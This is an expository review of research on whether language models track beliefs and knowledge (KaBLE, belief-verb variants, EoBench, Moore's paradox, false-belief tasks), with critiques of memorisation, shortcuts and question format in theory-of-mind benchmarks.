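The preprint's averages were lower, at 80.7 percent for other people's beliefs and 54.4 percent for a user's false beliefs. Models improved more on other people's beliefs than on the user's, so the gap widened from 26 percentage points in the preprint to 32 among the newer models in the published version.

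Suzgun and colleagues tested models on statements such as "James knows that Mary knows that X." Some models did well when asked whether Mary knows X but did worse when asked whether X is true or whether James knows it. Under Cohen's rules, the statement entails that James knows X, so "undeterminable" would be a wrong answer. Because KaBLE accepts that answer, its question about James cannot show whether a model draws this conclusion.

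Suzgun and colleagues also found that models judged true statements more accurately after "I know that" (92.1 percent) than without it (85.7 percent), and took this as a sign that models rely on surface cues. I think that is too harsh. A person's claim to know something is some evidence that it is true, and it is reasonable for a model to use that evidence when the answer is otherwise uncertain. The comparison included only true statements, so anything that made a model more likely to say "yes" would also have raised its score.

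### Why a model might deny what the user has just said

James Zou, who led the research, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. According to Zou, the model asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10 percent".

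This could happen for at least three reasons. The model may be unable to represent somebody as believing something false. It may represent the user's belief correctly but prioritize correcting it. Or it may interpret the question as being about brains. Zou leans towards a version of the first explanation, and says that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user.

The results for James and Mary make it unlikely that models are generally unable to keep a stated belief apart from the facts. Word matching alone would not explain why models did worse on "Do I believe that X?" than on "Does James believe that X?", because a model could answer either question by matching its words to the sentence before it, without representing any belief. Tests that imply what a character knows instead of stating it also provide some evidence against a general inability. According to *Belief-reality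 separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Trott and colleagues compared 41 open-weight models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to such implied knowledge.

The first person might be different because of how people use it in ordinary conversation. "I believe the library closes at six" is usually a cautious statement about the library, and a helpful reply is that it closes at seven. "James believes the library closes at six" is more likely to be about James. It is also very strange for a user to state a belief and immediately ask whether they hold it, and some people would probably assume the user was clumsily asking whether the belief was correct.

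### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested these explanations by changing the verb. They took KaBLE's 1,000 statements and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose", "was told" and "seriously doubt". Each question repeated the user's expression, as in "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", so the correct answer was always yes. Nguyen and Salim put all 18,000 questions to ten models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, but did not test the leading closed models.

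Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was higher on true claims than on false ones by 28 percentage points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims.

The gap between true and false beliefs varied widely between models. For "believe", it was 3 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and 7 for Llama 3.3 70B, but between 57 and 61 for three of the four Qwen models. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged 94 percent of the true beliefs and 33 percent of the false ones. Moving "yes" to second or third among the options made little difference to that model, and no model's accuracy fell sharply, so a preference for the first option does not explain the gap.

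#### Doubt and memory

Doubt is the most useful of the 18 expressions because a person who doubts a false claim is right, so two possible errors would produce opposite gaps. After "I seriously doubt that X", a model that ignored the user and answered "Is X true?" would say "no" to every false claim and be marked wrong, so the gap would still be positive. A model that judged whether the user was right would say "yes" to the false claims and "no" to the true ones, so the gap would be negative.

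The gap was negative, with 69 percent correct on false claims and 54 percent on true ones. This suggests that models were often judging the user's opinion, which is closer to correcting the user than to forgetting about them. But that cannot fully explain the results. When Nguyen and Salim told the models to check the facts first, accuracy on the false claims fell to 61 percent, although a model that was judging the user's doubt should have become more likely to answer "yes".

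Although "vaguely remember" tops the list, its result calls for caution. *Remember* is factive, so a model that answers "no" when X is false may be taking the verb literally. This cannot explain the 49-point gap for "am certain", because people are often certain of things that are false.

Six of the expressions gave the user's confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100, as in "I am 80% confident that X". When the stated confidence was 80 percent or lower, the five largest models were right at least 73 percent of the time on both true and false claims. At 100 percent, their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims but changed by less than 5 points on true ones. Models seem readier to contradict a user who claims to be certain.

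#### Telling the models not to check facts

Nguyen and Salim then added one of three instructions to the question. The table gives average accuracy on false claims, in percent.

| Expression | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
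| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

A single sentence raised accuracy on ordinary beliefs from 48 to 81 percent. That gain would be hard to explain if the models could not represent a false belief. Nguyen and Salim call the failure "task confusion", meaning that the models checked whether the claim was true instead of reporting the belief.

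All three instructions also mentioned that the question was about the user's stated belief. That reminder may explain why the models improved slightly even when they were free to check the facts. It also means the experiment does not distinguish a model that misinterpreted the question from one that interpreted it correctly but still corrected the user. Telling either model that its job is not to check facts should help.

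The 81 percent is also hard to interpret because every correct answer was "yes". An instruction that only made models more agreeable would have produced the same rise. Nguyen and Salim suggest that later work include questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", where agreeing is wrong.

The models' written explanations fit the idea that checking facts interferes with answering questions about belief. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sorted 9,000 of these explanations by the kind of reasoning they contained, and its labels matched the researchers' fairly well on a sample they sorted by hand. In 43 percent of the explanations, the model had checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, 25 percent of the answers with such a check were right, compared with 76 percent of those without one. For example, when asked whether the user supposed something about the First Crusade,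 Gemma 3 12B replied that the question was whether the statement was true, corrected the name of the pope, and answered "no".

That reply is a plain misreading of the question. It is less clear how common such misreadings are, since many other explanations may have involved judging the user.

Nguyen and Salim also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier word when it produces the next one. In nine of the ten models, attention to a false claim was significantly higher before wrong answers than before right ones. When they reduced this attention, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 percent. Its accuracy fell by only three points when it was asked whether the same claims were true, so it had not merely become more likely to say "yes". The other nine models gained about one point at most, and one of them got worse, so the experiment provides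 good evidence about one small model but not much about models in general.

Letting models answer freely would better separate correction from misreading. A model correcting the user could write, "Yes, you've told me you believe that, but it's a myth," which acknowledges the belief and corrects it. Multiple-choice tests don't allow that answer. If a model had misread the question as one about knuckles, its answer would discuss only knuckles.

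### When a belief changes the answer about the world

A model can also make the opposite mistake and answer with someone's stated belief instead of the fact. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, measured this with EoBench, a set of 65,778 items. They replaced each of 3,462 facts with a false alternative and expressed that alternative in 19 ways. For example, the user says that London is the capital of France, that it might be, or that "my brother believes" it is.

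The model then answered two questions, whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. It counted as following the user only if it said "no" to Paris and "yes" to London, and as relying on its memory only if it gave the opposite answers. Its context-following rate is *C* / (*C* + *M*), where *C* is the number of times it followed the user and *M* is the number of times it relied on memory. Before the test, Du and colleagues removed any fact that the model could not get right without the user's remark. They tested 18 models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters, and dropped two that knew too few of the facts.

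Reports of what somebody believes, such as "my brother believes", were among the expressions that least persuaded the models to change their answers, along with hedged statements, questions and counterfactuals. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive, as were appeals to authority and sentences in the style of someone talking to a small child. The weak effect of belief reports is what one would expect of a model that understands that people can believe false things.

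Following the user is not always a mistake in this test. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also highly persuasive, and a model that then agrees London is the capital may only be accepting the premise. Larger Llama and Gemma models tended to follow the user less, but the Qwen chat models followed the user at a high rate regardless of size.

EoBench has no question about what the brother thinks the capital is, so it cannot show whether a model that sticks to Paris has also kept track of his belief. KaBLE tests both the fact and the belief, because its questions for every statement include "I believe that X. Is it true that X?" and "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?". When X is false, a model that keeps the belief apart from the facts must answer "no" or "undeterminable" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

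Giving credit only when a model correctly answers both the question about the belief and the question about the fact would fix much of what is wrong with KaBLE's scoring. On false statements, a program that always said "yes" or always said "no" would score zero, and so would a model that took both questions to be asking whether the statement is true. This is the same idea as requiring every answer about a faux pas story to be right, and it would need no new questions.

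### Moore's paradox

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without a given person believing it, but nobody can sensibly say it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942. The usual explanation is that anyone who sincerely states something implies that they believe it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the first half implied. "It is raining, but James doesn't believe that it is" doesn't have this problem.

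Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models notice this. They used 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings:

- **Moore's ending:** "but I don't believe that"
- **Sensible ending:** "but that's okay"
- **Contradiction:** "but it isn't"

Twelve models read that a person called Robin had sincerely said each sentence, and then judged whether it made sense. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, they accepted the sensible sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them.

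The researchers then checked whether the models had only learned to reject a familiar string of words. Rewording the second half or inserting other material in the middle did not make any family of models accept the sentence more often, but changing the situation did. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense here because reading a sentence aloud does not commit anyone to believing it.

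Acceptance rose by 53 points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they did not. The classroom setting by itself had much less effect. The first half of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" is not on the worksheet, and acceptance of that sentence in the same setting fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. So the models responded to whether Robin was stating something or only reading it.

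Zheng and colleagues doubt that the models reached their answers by reasoning about Robin. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had and what she believed. The models rated how likely she was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, they rated how likely each situation was, given that she had said a particular sentence. A listener who reasons about the speaker should consider only situations in which the speaker would have said the sentence.

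The models often failed to keep a stated belief apart from the facts. For example, Robin has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but looks down and cannot believe it. Most of the models expected her to say that it was not safe, and ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe that". When told that she had said it, the same models judged this situation likely. Depending on the model family, they accepted between 2 and 34 percent of the situations that they had ruled out. With reasoning on, they accepted between 27 and 58 percent.

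The mismatch is less damaging than it looks. When somebody has said something odd, a listener has to find the least strange explanation, even if most speakers would have chosen other words. Zheng and colleagues gave the ratings task only to models, so their results don't show whether people would have been more consistent.

The models' written reasoning is better evidence for the researchers' view, although it may not show everything that led to an answer, and the researchers had only summaries of Haiku's. Moore's paradox is a standard example in philosophy, and the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their traces. Without a background story, 70 percent of the 12 models' traces went from a rule about assertion, or the name of the paradox, to the answer "no". No model used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she was in a position to say in any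 of the 1,741 traces.

Haiku applied the rule even where it did not fit. It cited the rule every time it judged the walkway sentence, and about half the time it rejected the sentence on that basis, even though Robin's fear made the sentence reasonable. Familiarity seems to have misled GPT-5 in a similar way on the muddy children puzzles.

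## Deciding whether a score shows understanding of what others know

Suppose a new model answers 90 percent of the belief questions on a faux pas test correctly, and 85 percent of a set of epistemic entailment items. Both scores are well above what it would get by always giving the most frequent answer, but either could come from something much simpler than keeping track of what people know. Five simpler explanations are common enough to check every time.

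| Rival explanation | Check | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the items | Write new items with the same logic | Similar scores on old and new items |
| The model has a habitual answer | Add items on which the habit is wrong | High scores for each correct answer separately |
| Word statistics favour the right answer | Balance the wording and change only what the character knows | Answers change with what the character knows |
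| The model notices rudeness but not ignorance | Keep the remark and change what the speaker knows | Belief answers change, though the remark doesn't |
| The score depends on the question format | Ask for the same answer in several ways | Similar scores each time |

### Memorised items

The clinical faux pas stories are old and easy to find, and parts of BIG-bench ended up in GPT-4's training data. The usual way to check for memorisation is to write new items. For *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues added five new faux pas stories to the ten from the child test. GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B scored about the same on both sets, while people did slightly better on the new one. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new stories, which is consistent with memorisation, but it also failed nearly all the old ones, so memorisation can't have helped it much.

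Five new stories are weak evidence. The researchers calculated that GPT-4's results were only about 1.3 times as likely if the two sets of stories were equally hard for it as if one set was harder.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used 40 new false-belief tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021.

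However, a model that has been trained on hundreds of versions of the Sally and Anne story may still recognise the plot when a new item changes the wording, names and furniture. New items also become less useful over time, because developers of closed models can keep updating the models with questions that researchers have sent in. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, call this "training away". They compare it to a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Adding an entry whenever someone finds an error raises the machine's scores without changing its method.

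One recommendation is to test open models, because their weights stay fixed, but this doesn't help someone whose score comes from a closed model. For a closed model, the best substitute is probably to keep a set of stories private, test each version of the model on only some of them, and record which version answered.

### A habitual answer

Strachan and colleagues gave each story three endings to detect a habit of attributing ignorance. Kosinski's tasks similarly check for a habit of attributing false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside, so she should think the bag contains chocolate. In three controls, she should know it contains popcorn because she opens the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her and she believes it. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories. Each of the eight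 stories had two prompts, one about the contents and one about Sam's belief, and a model had to get all 16 right to solve the task.

GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the 40 tasks. If its mistakes were independent, it must have answered about 98 percent of the individual prompts correctly, which it could not have done by following a fixed habit. The score of a late version of GPT-3 fell from 60 percent to 20 percent when Kosinski added the controls.

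Most of that fall may come from requiring more correct answers, rather than from the controls exposing a habit. Before the controls, a task presumably had four prompts, two for the false-belief story and two for its reversal. A model that gets all four right 60 percent of the time, and does equally well on each further set of four, will get all 16 right about 13 percent of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.13). GPT-3 got all 16 right 20 percent of the time, so the controls need not have been harder for it than the original stories. Researchers who add controls should report the score on the controls alone as well as the combined score.

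Shapira and colleagues give a clearer example of a habit. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move.

For entailment items, the check is to split the score by template and by label, which is how RoBERTa-large's verb shortcuts came to light.

### Word statistics

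A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so it can correctly predict where someone will look for an object without considering what that person knows. Hu and colleagues give an example in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. In one scenario, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he is there. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. The passages remove the simplest cues to the answer, frequency and order, by mentioning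 both places twice and varying which comes first and which comes last.

Fourteen of the 41 models gave reliably different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best models chose the right place 74.5 percent of the time, and the average was 56.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about eight points higher. Seven larger models, most of them with 70 billion parameters or more, did no better than the best of the 41.

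The 613 readers included in the human results scored 82.7 percent. The original researchers had excluded 513 others who got a question about the object's true location wrong. The models had no such filter, so the comparison somewhat favors people.

Trott and colleagues also checked whether word statistics could account for people's answers. If they could, knowing whether David had seen the move would not improve a prediction of those answers that already used the probability a model assigned to each place. For all 41 models, it improved the prediction a great deal. The best model's probabilities explained only about a quarter of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage.

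Everything a language model does comes from patterns in text, including any ability it has to track who saw what. A test of that ability should therefore rule out shallow patterns, such as a preference for the place mentioned first. Balanced passages rule out several of these.

#### How "thinks" changes the answer

Half of the passages ended with a verb of belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") and half with an action ("David looks for the wine in the"). Both people and models named the old place more often after "thinks", with odds about 2.8 times as high for people and about 2.9 times as high for the median model. In contrast, what David had seen affected people's answers more than any model's.

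Trott and colleagues suggest that a non-factive verb hints that the belief is mistaken. Somebody who says "David thinks it's in the garage" often means that it isn't. Under Cohen's rules, *think* implies nothing about whether the belief is true, so people and models may infer more from the verb than the answer key allows. The passages never use *know* in the final sentence, so they don't show how a factive verb would compare.

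The wording of the passages may be a simpler explanation. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) uses the same passages and quotes an ending of the form "goes to get the book from the". Someone can only get a book from where it is, so this ending favours the new place whatever the character believes.

Either way, the old place is the right answer whenever the character has missed the move. A test made up only of false-belief stories that end in "thinks" will therefore inflate every test-taker's score. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which reuses these passages, warns that results from them may not carry over to other stories. Trott and colleagues also left out the leading closed models, which may well do better.

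### Rudeness without ignorance

If the critical speakers lack the key fact and the other speakers know it, a model may get even the belief questions right by judging the tone of each remark.

The cleanest check keeps a remark the same and changes only what the speaker knows. One of the six experiments that Jones and colleagues ran works this way. A speaker says "It's cold in here", but the heater is broken. She is probably asking somebody to turn it on if she doesn't know it's broken, and probably just complaining if she does. A reader can only tell which she means by considering what she knows. The main model in the study, a 2022 version of GPT-3, matched people on several of the experiments but made systematic errors on others, especially where it had to use somebody's knowledge to work out what they meant.

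The café story adapts easily into two versions. Priya tells the customers in the queue that her father painted the picture on the wall. Leo is standing in the queue in one version and outside locking his bicycle in the other. In both, he reaches the counter a minute later and says, "That picture is a bit gloomy." The belief question is whether he knew who had painted it. A program that judges only the tone of the remark must give the same answer both times, so it will be right about exactly one version in each such pair.

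### Question format

A model's score can depend on whether a researcher takes its most probable answer, has it pick a letter, or lets it reason before answering. On SocialIQa, a test about everyday social situations, Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 55, 60 and 68 percent with these three methods, respectively. GPT-4's score instead fell from 79 percent when it picked a letter to 72 percent when it reasoned first. Trott and colleagues found a smaller effect when they turned their unfinished sentences into questions. The average score of 21 chat-style models rose from 59.4 to 62 percent, but the best models did not improve.

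The wording of the belief question can matter far more than any of this, as it did when Strachan and colleagues asked GPT-4 what was *more likely*.

Shapira and colleagues argue that a model with a robust ability should do well in every format. That is the right standard for deciding whether to let a model talk to vulnerable people, and the lowest score is the most relevant to that decision. But a model that succeeds in one format, with every shortcut excluded, has still shown that it can do the task. Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish testing a product for safety from finding out what a model can do.

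### Altered stories

In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to two of Kosinski's false-belief tasks and found that GPT-3 failed them. In one, the bag with the misleading label is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. Shapira and colleagues wrote up to four such changes for each of Kosinski's stories. The table gives GPT-4's scores on belief questions in stories where somebody moves an object.

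| Version of the story | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Original false-belief story | 97.5% |
| Somebody the character trusts tells them about the move | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 68.8% |
| The object is on top of the containers, in plain view | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 0% |

An older version of GPT-3 had scored 71.4 and 66.7 percent on the last two. Each category had only about 15 stories, but a fall from two-thirds to zero is hard to attribute to chance. The newer model had apparently become better at the familiar story, but also more likely to answer other stories as if they were the same.

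The results would be more damaging if people found the altered stories easy, but the 757 people Strachan and colleagues tested on similar stories failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, point out that the models still did significantly worse than people. They also accept that an altered story tests more than theory of mind. A reader has to know what "transparent" means, connect it with what Sam can see, and decide why the writer mentioned the label, since details in ordinary writing usually matter.

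Kosinski had made a similar objection, comparing tasks with transparent bags to an intelligence test that poor children failed because they had never heard of a regatta. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that traced many of these errors to gaps in models' knowledge of the physical world. But GPT-5.1's trouble with CogToM's "see-know" task suggests that the problem remains.

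A failure on an altered story counts against a model only if people get that story right and the model can answer a plain question about the alteration, such as "Can Sam see what is in the bag?" Of the alterations Strachan and colleagues tried, the one in which the character hears about the move comes closest to meeting the first condition.

### Likely conclusions and certain ones

A faux pas test requires readers to accept a conclusion that is only probably true, which would be a mistake on an entailment test. The original café story never states that Leo didn't know who painted the picture, but the reader has to infer this because it is by far the most likely explanation. On an entailment item, if Michael thinks that a shop is open, it probably is, but his belief doesn't entail that it is.

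| A respondent who accepts a conclusion only if it... | "Did Leo know who painted it?" | "Michael thinks that X, therefore X" |
|---|---|---|
| must be true | "Can't tell" (wrong) | "Doesn't follow" (right) |
| is probably true | "No" (right) | "Follows" (wrong) |
| meets the standard that the question sets | "No" (right) | "Doesn't follow" (right) |

The same cautious habit can therefore lower a model's faux pas score and raise its entailment score without changing what the model understands about Leo or Michael. People seem less cautious. They do well on faux pas tests, but in Bio and Khemlani's experiment they often accepted conclusions that Cohen's rules reject.

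GPT-4's results in 2023 look more like people's than like a cautious reader's. Of the 15 models that Shapira and colleagues tested, it had the highest question-level score on the faux pas items and the second-lowest on the entailment items. The prompts may explain this. For the faux pas items, the researchers told the models to choose the most probable answer when in doubt. The prompt for the entailment items set no standard, and GPT-4 may have applied the same one there.

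Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Without the three Jurassic-2 models that apparently gave the same label to every entailment item, it is about +0.17. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. These results don't justify using one test to predict the other, or averaging the two into a single score for theory of mind.

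To find out whether a gap between the scores comes from caution, a researcher can ask what *must* be true and what is *probably* true for both kinds of item. After the café story, the researcher asks whether Leo must have been unaware and whether he probably was. After "Michael thinks that the shop is open", the questions are whether the shop must be open and whether it probably is. A model that understands the difference between "must" and "probably" will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second for both items, while a model with a fixed attitude to uncertainty will give the same answer to both questions.

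### Whether theory of mind shares machinery with language use

Even a score that passes all these checks doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked inside models for evidence of whether theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) depend on the same internal parts. In people, the two seem to involve overlapping brain areas, and understanding a faux pas plausibly takes both.

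One study compared the scores of 48 open models on 22 theory of mind datasets and 16 pragmatic ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory of mind score also predicted its pragmatic score better than its results on two general language tests did.

In 20 of the models, they then searched for units (the individual numbers that a network passes from layer to layer) that responded differently to stories about minds than to comparable stories without them. In one story about minds, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them while he is out for a run. A comparison story describes an out-of-date bus schedule, which is wrong about the world but has no beliefs. The researchers set these units to zero, up to 1 percent of the total, and reran the tests. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units that had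 responded least.

Averaged over all models and story sets, switching off the mind-related units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatic tests modestly more than switching off the control units did. The estimated drop from switching off the control units was about three-quarters as large.

Scores on the general language tests did not clearly fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of similar size. The data did not support the researchers' prediction of a larger effect on pragmatic reasoning than on general language. The researchers did not test Cohen's items, but one of their language tests was SNLI, the source of Cohen's captions, so a more precise result could have shown whether ordinary entailment and reasoning about minds rely on different units.

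Some of the same units also mattered for entity tracking, which means remembering where things are as they move during a story. Following any story about a moved marble requires this. The shared units may therefore keep track of information in many kinds of stories, with or without people in them. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

### Whether passing is enough

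Shapira and colleagues argue that a model that fails one theory of mind test doesn't have theory of mind in general, and that a model that passes may have used a shortcut. The second claim is hard to dispute after the results above. The first is too strict. Applied to people, it would disqualify many of the 757 adults who read the altered stories. It would also disqualify a model that understood a faux pas but tended to answer "can't tell".

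Kosinski puts more weight on success than on failure. A shortcut might produce the right answers to one false-belief story, but it is much less likely to produce the different patterns of answers that eight closely matched stories require. On this view, no number of failed tests can show that an ability is absent.

Kosinski also argues that we credit other people with minds because of how they behave, and Alan Turing thought we should judge machines the same way. The philosopher John Searle objected that somebody could answer questions in Chinese by following written instructions without understanding the language. Kosinski replies that a brain can understand Chinese even though no single brain cell does. These arguments don't show that GPT-4 has theory of mind, and Kosinski leaves that for readers to decide.

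The final version of Kosinski's paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. In 2025 the journal published a critical letter by Pang, Pang and colleagues, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They compare the question with research on animals, where scientists try to exclude simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting a chimpanzee with theory of mind. The sudden rise in scores makes them think developers may have trained newer models on false-belief tasks. Such training would make a model attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, so they propose checking for this with stories about transparent containers. They also want tests with radically different patterns, since changing the names and objects in an old plot isn't enough.

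The second proposal is better. Many people also got the transparent-container tasks wrong, and training on the test is not a plausible explanation for their errors. Kosinski had already accepted that models learn from similar stories, and argued that children do too. The disagreement is partly about whether learning from many examples counts against an ability or is how one acquires it. Stories with an unfamiliar structure would help by showing how far the learning extends.

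A test may also measure theory of mind in people but something else in models. Jones and colleagues agree that passing a human test doesn't show that a model has theory of mind, but they point out that inventing new tests for models without trying them on people doesn't help. Psychologists at least designed the older tests carefully and checked what they measure. But people's scores on different theory of mind tests often don't correlate, so it is unclear whether there is a single ability that they all measure.

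Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute arises because some studies ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it computes them in the same way. Studies that report success have mostly asked the first question, and studies that use altered stories have mostly asked the second, so both sides can be right. Hu and colleagues prefer the second question.

Recent reviews tend to support that division. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, conclude that models perform much like people but differ in their internal processes. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites evidence that a model may be able to solve current benchmarks without simulating mental states. Tsvilodub and colleagues reply in part that people may also use easier rules of thumb instead of reasoning about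 minds, so the human standard may not reflect only that reasoning.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, reports the more practical criticism that most benchmarks test only "literal" theory of mind, not whether a model acts on what it has worked out. The tests described here have this limit. A model may explain exactly why Lisa should not have insulted Jill's new curtains, and then make a similar remark to a user who has just mentioned redecorating. To test for this, a researcher would have to mention the key fact early in a long conversation, give the model a chance to say the wrong thing, and see whether it does.
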